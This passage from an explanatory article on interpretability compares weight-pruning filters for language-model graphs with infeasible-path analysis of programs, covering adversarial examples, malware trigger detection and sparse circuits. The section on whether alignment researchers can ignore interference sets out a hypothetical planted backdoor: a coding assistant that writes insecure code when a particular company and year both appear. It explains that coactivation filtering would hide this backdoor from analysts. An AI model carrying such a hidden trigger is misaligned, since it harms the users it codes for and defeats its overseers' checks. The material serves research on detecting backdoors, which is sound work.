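It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to larger models. The tiny model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so it may contain harmful weights that longer training would have reduced. Some of its transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and its attention heads probably do too. In a deep network, the effect of an early weight passes through many later layers, so the short formulas for effectiveness no longer apply. Turner and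 colleagues say that neither measure scales well to the largest models, except perhaps for weights that lead directly to the logits.

### Deleting a path and deleting a weight

Removing an infeasible path from a program's graph is different because no execution follows that path, so the remaining graph still covers everything the program can do. Pathade and Khedker's analysis is guaranteed to keep every feasible fact, however many infeasible segments it excludes.

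Deletions can even make further progress easier. *SLR path sensitive analysis through infeasible path detection* (2008) describes a method that runs an imprecise analysis forwards and backwards through a program to find infeasible paths, then excludes them. Repeating this lets the method prove more and more properties of the program.

The analyst's answer can still change unexpectedly. Some analyzers work from a *path expression*, a formula describing a set of paths. According to *Refinement of path expressions for static analysis*, an expression that covers fewer paths can produce a less precise result. This makes the report worse but doesn't affect the program.

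Some weights in a network are almost as safe to delete as infeasible paths. Suppose a positive weight connects two features that are never active together in a sample of text. Whenever the source is active, the target is inactive despite the positive input it receives. Deleting the weight would lower that input, so the target would stay inactive. One can therefore delete all such positive weights together without changing any activation in the sample. Unlike the deletion of an infeasible path, this is guaranteed only for the texts in the sample. The guarantee also doesn't hold for negative weights, because deleting one might activate a target it had suppressed.

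The weight from "IN" to "utions" is different because it is both harmful and in use. A logit has no threshold that could block the weight's effect. A filter that removes only unused weights therefore has to keep it, since removing it would change the model's behavior.

Whether that change is acceptable depends on what the graph is for. Leaving out harmful weights makes the graph clearer for an analyst who wants to know what the model has learned about language, but it may remove the cause of a particular mistake that an analyst wants to explain. In this respect, a harmful weight is more like a bug in code that runs than like an infeasible path, although none of these papers makes the comparison. If a bug were left out of a program's graph, the graph would describe a better program instead of the one that is running.

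## What if an input uses a connection that was never seen in use?

Deleting a positive weight that went unused in a sample of text is safe for that sample. But people will give the model other texts, and on some of them the features that the weight connects may both be active. A proof of infeasibility would rule this out for every input, while a count of zero only puts an upper bound on how often it happens.

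### What a count of zero supports

Suppose two features are active together on a fraction p of all tokens, and someone checks n tokens picked independently at random. The chance of finding no coactivation is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So if they find none, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. For the 150 million tokens that Ameisen and colleagues checked, the bound is about 2 in 100 million.

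A pair of features at this bound would be active together 20,000 times in a trillion tokens of similar text, and a widely used model could process that many. Most pairs are probably far below the bound. In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, two unrelated features of average frequency would be active together on about one token in 13 billion. That is still about 77 times in a trillion tokens, so even pairs that are active together only by chance will eventually occur.

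The bound applies to one pair chosen in advance, but a filter covers a huge number of them. If a million pairs had a true rate of 2 in 100 million, about 50,000 of them would show no coactivation in the sample.

Tokens from the same document are not independent either. Suppose the sample consists of 150,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and two features are active together on 50 tokens of every document about a rare subject and nowhere else. The sample then provides only 150,000 independent chances to find the subject, so up to 3 in 150,000 documents, or 1 in 50,000, could be about it. That allows a coactivation rate of one in a million tokens, 50 times the bound above.

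The calculation also assumes that future text resembles the sample, which came from the CLT's training data. If a hospital uses the model on medical records and the sample contained none, the count gives no bound for that use. It also gives no bound when someone deliberately chooses text to make the two features activate together.

### Code that waits for a trigger

Program tests have the same weaknesses. The Michelangelo virus does damage only on 6 March. An analyst who ran it 10,000 times on 1 July would see no damage, and the formula would give a damage rate of at most 3 in 10,000 runs, but the rate on 6 March is 100%. Because all the test runs share a date, they test this trigger no better than a single run would.

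Varying the date helps only if the trigger is broad enough. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, by Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, gives the example of a worm that floods a website with traffic at 10:06 on 9 November. A run at a random minute of the year has a 1 in 525,600 chance of starting the attack, so an analyst would need about 1.6 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet the trigger is visible in the machine code as four comparisons, which check the day, hour, month and minute.

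Analysts can find such code by exploring paths that their runs did not take. BDA does this by simulating paths without running the program. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda) describes a tool that runs the malware and can rewind it. The tool labels inputs such as the current time, file contents and network data, and follows them through the program. When a branch depends on a labelled input, the tool saves a snapshot of the program's memory. Later it restores the snapshot, changes the input so that the branch goes the other way, and resumes the program.

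For example, suppose a program reads x = 2, checks that x > 0, and then prints a message only if x < 2. To explore the path that prints the message, the tool needs a value below 2 but above 0, so it changes x to 1. It also has to change every copy of x and every value the program has computed from x. Otherwise, the program's memory would be inconsistent, and the tool might follow a path that no real input can produce.

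Moser and colleagues tested the tool on 308 malware samples received from an anti-virus company in July 2006. Of these, 229 read at least one of the labelled inputs, and 172 used one to decide a branch. Exploring the alternatives increased code coverage by more than 10% for 151 samples, and more than tripled it for 43 of those. The largest increase, over 3,400%, was for a worm called Plexus.B, which does its work only if its own file name contains "upu.exe". The analysts' copy had a different name, so an ordinary run would have missed almost everything. A virus called Kriz copies itself into a system folder the first time it runs and does harm only if it finds the copy already there.

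Coverage is only a rough measure of how much an analyst learns. Many samples exit immediately if another copy is already running, and exploring that branch reveals little else. The tool also stopped after 100 seconds per sample, leaving unexplored paths in 42% of samples.

Brumley and colleagues add a constraint solver for more complicated conditions. Their tool, MineSweeper, treats the trigger inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions for each path. If the solver finds values that satisfy them, MineSweeper runs the malware with those values so the analyst can watch what it does. In nine minutes, it found that a version of the NetSky worm attacks on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 in the morning. In 28 minutes, it found the two dates in February 2004 when the MyDoom worm attacks, and the date when it stops spreading. These results matched what was publicly known about the worms, but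 Brumley and colleagues tested only four programs.

A recording made in March would show a count of zero for both MyDoom's attack and the dead branch of an opaque predicate, although the attack can run on other dates and the dead branch can never run. The solver can tell them apart, but it sometimes runs out of time. Suppose a program attacks if the SHA-1 hash of its input equals a certain number. A hash is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so the solver is unlikely to find an input that triggers the attack, and random tests won't either, though whoever wrote the program may well know one.

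### Adversarial examples as interference

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. Attackers usually find the change by calculating which small adjustments to the input most increase the network's error. One hypothesis is that these adjustments work through interference.

Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 other features, positively with some and negatively with the rest. If an ordinary input shifts each of the 400 by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the feature's input typically changes by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the signs can choose shifts of the same size whose effects all add up, changing the feature's input by 0.4. A negative bias of 0.1 would offset the first change but not the second.

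Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that toy networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attack as they represented more features. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are other convincing explanations.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability and whether vulnerability causes superposition. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Across the networks, the features ranged from always active to active on only 10% of inputs. The rarer the features, the more of them a network represented. They then attacked the networks by adding changes to the inputs that were a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed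 opposite pairs.

They also trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs (*adversarial training*). These networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, the ordinary network had twice the average interference of the robust one. But the robust networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

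Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because the true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis took existing versions of the image classifier ResNet18, adversarially trained at different strengths, and trained *sparse autoencoders* on each. These resemble transcoders but reproduce a layer's activations from those same activations. At a given number of active features, the autoencoders had smaller errors on the more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard fine detail in the images, which would leave the autoencoders less to reproduce.

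Attacked images activated more autoencoder features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, a strong attack that adjusts the image in many steps raised the average from 126 active features to 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. One would expect this pattern if strong attacks spread through many overlapping features, but it doesn't show that the overlap caused the wrong answers.

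### An attack that changes only unrelated inputs

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the right answer is known even after an attack (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). The network receives an amount of evidence for each of several classes, compresses these amounts into fewer dimensions and must pick the class with the most evidence.

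The pentagon described earlier gives a small version of this task, with five classes in place of the five features. The score for a class is its own evidence, plus 0.31 times the evidence for its two neighbours, minus 0.81 times the evidence for the other two. An attacker now raises the evidence for class 3 by 0.1 and lowers that for class 5 by 0.1:

| Class | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
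|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.44 | 0.4 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.2 | −0.28 |

The attacker didn't change the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence by a wide margin, but the network now predicts class 2.

Stevinson and colleagues derive the most efficient attack of this kind. If w_i is the direction of class i, the attacker should change the evidence for class i in proportion to

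w_i · (w_target − w_source),

where the source is the right class and the target is the wrong one the attacker wants. For the pentagon, this comes to 1.12 for class 3 and −1.12 for class 5, but only 0.69 for the target and −0.69 for the source. The best attack therefore changes the unrelated classes more than the two it is about.

A standard attack algorithm, which doesn't use this formula, found nearly the same changes as the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A similarity of 1 would mean identical directions, and random changes average 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

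The task also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another. When the amounts of evidence were independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output, which gave them some control over superposition in a more realistic network. For each successful attack, they used the class directions to predict its effects on the classes other than the source and target, then compared these predictions with the actual effects. With ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 59%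 of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one, but the pattern also appeared without a narrow layer. When a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Attacks on the ten-dimensional network still succeeded, and interference between its class directions explains little about them. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, or something else. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make a more modest claim, which the evidence so far supports, that superposition is sufficient to produce them. They describe their account as an addition to existing ones.

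Even that claim is a problem for anyone who filters weights by coactivation. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data, and the filter removes the weights between such features. If we deleted every weight between different classes in the pentagon, each score would equal the evidence for its class and the attack would fail. An analyst who tested the filtered graph would wrongly conclude that the real network is safe from this attack.

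### Can alignment researchers ignore interference?

According to Olah and colleagues, whether interference weights matter for safety may depend on the goal. If these weights help cause adversarial examples, they matter for protecting a model against attacks. Alignment research is more concerned with whether a model has learned to pursue aims its developers didn't intend. For that, Olah and colleagues care most about the real weights, because they regard interference as essentially noise that the model would be better off without. On this view, any hidden aim produced by training would be in weights that do something useful for the model.

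They say that this claim needs serious scrutiny and that they aren't fully convinced of it. They do think it is quite likely true, or at least that interference matters much less for alignment than real weights do. If the claim is false, a global description of a model could not leave interference out, and they suggest that whether such descriptions are possible at all may depend on whether it can be left out.

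Suppose a feature t makes a coding assistant write programs with a security hole, and t activates when its input exceeds 1.5. Feature s is active in texts about a certain company, and feature u in texts about a certain year. Both have a strength of 1 when active and a virtual weight of 1 to t, so together they activate t, but neither does alone.

If s and u are each active on one token in 100,000 and are independent, they are active together on one token in 10 billion. A sample of 150 million tokens would contain 0.015 such tokens on average. The sample will therefore almost certainly contain no token on which s or u is active together with t, unless other features activate t there. If there is no such token, ERA and TWERA will be zero for both weights. In a trillion tokens of similar text, s and u would be active together about 100 times. If the company itself starts using the assistant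 in that year, they might be active together many times a day.

Someone may have created these weights by planting training examples in which this company and this year led to insecure code. The weights would then be real, because they reduce the loss on those examples, and the model would have learned the kind of hidden behaviour that alignment researchers want to find. The weights may instead be an accident of how the features were packed, which would make them interference. The coactivation filter discards them in both cases. Measuring their helpfulness on the same sample wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because the sample doesn't contain the trigger. So even if Olah and colleagues are right that alignment researchers can ignore interference, a coactivation count of zero doesn't establish that a weight is interference.

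The accidental version would harm the company as much as the planted one, but it is much less likely, because most accidental connections would produce nonsense rather than working insecure code. Ignoring them is therefore fairly reasonable if the only concern is what the model does on ordinary text, but less so if someone may be searching for inputs that combine them into something harmful.

A weight's classification can also change with the text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a harmful weight from "IN" to "utions". If a company named a product "INutions", that weight would help the model predict texts about the product.

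An analyst who keeps the raw weights can still look for the trigger. The condition "s and u together" is in the weights, much as NetSky's date is in its machine code, although none of these papers makes the comparison. The analyst could search for combinations of sources that would activate t, then try to write a text that activates those sources. If the text activates them, the analyst has shown that the connection can be used. MineSweeper does a similar check when it runs malware with the solver's values. If the analyst finds no such text, the connection might still be usable.

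Switching on s and u artificially inside the network would be easier, but it might put the network into a state that no text can produce, like the inconsistent memory that Moser and colleagues had to avoid. The search is also large. With 10 million possible sources, there are 50 trillion pairs to consider for a single target, and many of the pairs that pass the threshold would be due to interference. So an analyst would have to start with a short list of targets that would be dangerous if anything activated them.

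## Can spurious connections be avoided instead of filtered?

The filters in the previous sections all try to remove spurious connections from a graph that already has many. An analyst can instead describe only what happens on one input, or change the program's graph or the network's training so that fewer spurious connections arise.

### Following a single run

An *execution trace* lists, in order, the instructions a program executed on one input. If eax is 0, the trace of the eax/ebx program consists of lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The load in line 4 did not run, so nobody reading the trace would think the program sent the secret.

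A *dynamic slice* contains only the instructions in a trace that affected one chosen value. An analyst can find the slice for the value that line 7 passes to the send routine by working backwards. Line 7 read ebx, which line 1 had written. Line 7 ran only because line 6 didn't jump, which depended on the test in line 5. The slice is therefore lines 1, 5, 6 and 7, and every dependency in it occurred in the traced run.

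An attribution graph does something similar for a network, since it shows only the features that were active on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves. The graph's edges include direct influences within a token and influences that attention heads carry from one token to another, with each head's attention fixed at its values on that prompt. The input to a feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

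Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to keep the nodes that matter for the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, A² contains the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

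B = A + A² + A³ + …

For example, if one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 0.4 of a logit's input, this path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Removing the nodes with little influence on the answer typically makes the graph ten times smaller, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. A dynamic slice, by contrast, keeps every dependency, however small its effect.

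Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. An interference weight between two active features rightly stays in the graph, because it affected the run that the graph describes.

Both methods can miss why something did not happen. The slice above leaves out line 3, although the jump there kept the secret out of ebx. Similarly, an attribution graph leaves out the "can't answer" features that a familiar name has suppressed. Program analysts can fix this with a *relevant slice*, which adds any branch that could have changed the value by going the other way. But they usually rely on the control-flow graph to find these branches. Here the relevant slice would add line 3 because of path A, which no input can follow, so fixing the omission can let infeasible paths back in.

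Ameisen and colleagues suggest a similar repair, looking for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were switched off. This resembles the counterfactual calculation described earlier and also requires checking a very large number of pairs.

### One prompt and a substitute model

An attribution graph for one prompt may reveal little about another, even a similar one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features that promote "during" became more specialised as the transcoder got larger.

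Holding attention patterns fixed also hides part of the computation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adds the result to the graph.

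A more basic problem is that the graph describes the transcoder, which stands in for the model's MLP layers. To make the two agree on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between their outputs. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their contents came from. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph didn't show why the model refused.

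With the error nodes, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the substitute and the model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew with every further layer. An execution trace doesn't have this problem, because it records the program itself.

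One could avoid the substitute by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, does this and reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. But a sparse graph is only useful if people can tell what its nodes mean, and Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored substantially better than neurons on interpretability.

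### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip a step?

Networks often represent the same thing in several consecutive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the chain with features in the first layer that write to all later layers. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

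The shorter CLT graph is easier to read, but it may leave out part of what the model does. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features excite a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the model, the CLT misrepresents how the model works.

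A later experiment used a network whose workings were known because the researchers had set its weights by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs both layers to produce the answer.

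A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Anyone reading the CLT's graph would conclude that the network computes the answer in one step. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

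CLT training encourages such shortcuts. To keep most features inactive, it penalises each active feature according to the length of its concatenated decoders. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a concatenated length of √2, or about 1.41. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. If both options reproduce the layers equally well, training penalises the single feature less, whether or not the network has an intermediate step.

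It's harder to tell how often this happens in language models, since nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT2-small, the researchers' CLT had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B produces the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" when reciting the MIT software licence. The graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT graph had no such features, so the model appeared to have simply memorised the text.

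The experiment with the verb features is good evidence that these features affect the prediction. But the researchers concede that the CLT might still correctly show how the licence is stored, and that some of the intermediate structure might be an artifact of using separate transcoders.

One critic replied that an unfaithful graph matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the toy network on numbers other than 1 and −1. The researchers answered that two different methods can agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Which of them is right depends on what the graph is for. Any method that gives the right forecasts is enough for predicting a model's behaviour, but finding out whether the model reasons or repeats memorized answers requires knowing the steps it actually takes.

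The researchers' preferred remedy, which they had not tried, is to penalise each decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is 2 instead of 1.41. Another commenter had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers.

### Copying code to separate the paths

For a program, there is a way to get rid of infeasible paths that keeps the description valid for all inputs. The false leak in the eax/ebx program arises because two routes meet at line 5. An analyzer can give each route its own copy of lines 5 and 6:

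| Route to the second test | What its copy of line 6 does | Source of ebx |
|---|---|---|
| through line 4, with eax ≠ 0 | always jumps past the send | line 4 |
| by the jump from line 3, with eax = 0 | always continues to the send | line 1 |

It then deletes the two edges that no input can take. The new graph has only the two feasible paths, and an ordinary analysis of it finds that the program never sends the secret. Copying can also help when every path is feasible. In the earlier example where x and y are 1 and 2 on one branch and 2 and 1 on the other, separate copies of the addition would each give exactly 3.

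Restructuring a graph to remove infeasible paths can require exponentially many copies of its code. Suppose a program tests 20 independent flags and later tests them all again in the same order. The original graph needs only 40 branches, but on a feasible path the second round of tests must give the same answers as the first. A graph without infeasible paths therefore needs a separate copy of the point between the two rounds for every combination of answers, or 2²⁰ copies, which is more than a million. Pathade and Khedker give this exponential growth as a drawback of restructuring, and their own analysis attaches labels to facts instead of copying code.

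Thakur and Govindarajan (2008) limit the growth by first running an ordinary analysis to find the merges where useful information is lost. They then build a small automaton that records which way a path entered such a merge, and combine it with the control-flow graph. The combined graph has one copy of each block for every automaton state that can occur there. Finding the best restructuring is NP-hard, so their method has to trade precision against size. *Path Splitting*, a thesis on compiler optimisation, reports that copying code only where it was beneficial kept the increase in code size below 5% for realistic C programs. However, those copies were chosen to make programs faster, and removing most infeasible paths might take many more.

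### Training a network with few connections

Interference also comes from sharing, but of dimensions instead of code. Giving a network more room means training it differently, which produces a different network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

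This should reduce interference because it makes most virtual weights zero. Call each entry of the residual stream a channel, and suppose there are 2,000 of them. If one neuron writes to two channels and a later neuron reads from two, all chosen at random, the chance that they share a channel is about 0.2%. If they share none, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. In a dense network, both neurons use all the channels, so their virtual weight is almost never zero.

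This doesn't avoid the minimum interference derived earlier, which applies whenever unrelated features outnumber the dimensions. A sparse network needs more dimensions to represent the same features, so Gao and colleagues made their models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The wider models predicted better and had smaller circuits.

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

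The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in the whole network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

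Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens, so two brackets among 20 tokens give the same value as one bracket among 10. If this account is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model, not just the extracted circuit, makes this mistake. It also closes a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains a stray opening bracket. These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because they concern inputs that were not used to find it.

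A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in small sparse models, some units take part in several unrelated tasks.

Making only part of the network sparse takes less compute than making all of it sparse. Other researchers reduced the number of attention connections to about 0.4% of the original, in models with up to 7 billion parameters, without raising the loss. The weights of the MLP layers remained as dense as before.

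Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate the activations of each model into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's unit that represents the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They suggest that such pairs of models could help researchers study interference weights in dense models. But the sparse model is a substitute for the dense model, like a transcoder, and may work differently from it.

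### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the models used these circuits.

In one test, he made up a nonsensical task: the model had to continue a sentence with "is" if it was about a man and "when" if it was about a woman. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that got more than 95% of the cases right. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 units. The model never learned the nonsensical task, so the search can clearly assemble a circuit from parts that do something else.

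Individual units also changed roles. One was active on male names with a positive sign in the full model, but on female names with a negative sign in the extracted circuit. In another case, an attention head attended to an earlier name in the full model, but in the circuit it spread its attention evenly over all the words.

The most worrying result concerned sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori ran the search only on sentences about a man and a woman. A circuit can get these right by correctly matching the pronoun to the first person's sex, or by using the wrong rule of choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time on sentences with two men or two women, so it can't have relied on the wrong rule. Of 100 searches from different random starting points, 77 met the accuracy target on the original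 sentences, but many of those produced circuits that used only the wrong rule.

The search can go wrong because it chooses which units to remove, and it can choose units whose effects cancel. Suppose it keeps a unit that adds 1 to the correct logit and removes two that add 2 and −2. The output doesn't change, so the circuit appears complete even though the model uses all three units. One reader of Drori's post recommends putting some of the removed units back, chosen at random or by an adversary trying to break the circuit. Restoring just one of the two would change the output to 3 or −1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. *Interpreting LM parameters* uses such adversarially chosen removals to divide a language model's weights into components.

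Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. His version also set removed units to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, though he thinks the averages might have given more faithful ones. His results therefore don't refute the bracket circuit, whose predictions held for the complete model. They do show that a circuit can be small and accurate without being faithful. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, since their pruning doesn't directly optimise the accuracy of what remains, but he says someone should check.

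### Learning which virtual weights to keep

In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori leaves the language model alone and makes the connections between the features of its transcoders sparse. Every virtual weight gets a switch, which is either 1 or 0. A feature's activation is then

activation = σ(sum over earlier features of switch × virtual weight × their activation),

where σ is the nonlinear step that keeps most features inactive. Training adjusts the features and the switches together. It rewards accurate copies of the model's activations and penalises every switch that is on. Once training ends, the switches are the same for every text, so the result is a global graph, unlike an attribution graph.

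This differs from removing weights afterwards by coactivation or effectiveness because the features can adapt to having fewer connections. Unlike ERA, it can also keep a negative weight that completely suppresses its target, because turning off that weight's switch would let the target become active and make the copy worse.

Drori tried this on Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers. With about 100 connections per feature, many features and their strongest connections made sense, including a feature for capitalised words after "of". But the copies were poor. In this mode, each layer of features receives the output of the earlier features instead of the model's real activations, so errors build up even with every switch on. Many features also stopped activating during training, but this happened with ordinary transcoders too, so the switches can't be the only cause. Drori didn't check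 whether the connections were easier to understand than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, and he says the results hardly changed his view of whether the approach will work.

Some features may need hundreds of connections because the units are too specific. A feature might depend on separate features for elephants, lizards and cats when a single animal feature would do. No choice of switches can fix this. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identified the same need for a better basis.

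Memory is another obstacle, because a large CLT would need a switch for each of its trillions of feature pairs. Drori suggests first training without switches, then using coactivation counts to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each feature and learning switches only for those. This would make the memory requirement manageable, but choosing candidates by coactivation would, like ERA, miss many of the inhibitory connections that the switches could have kept.
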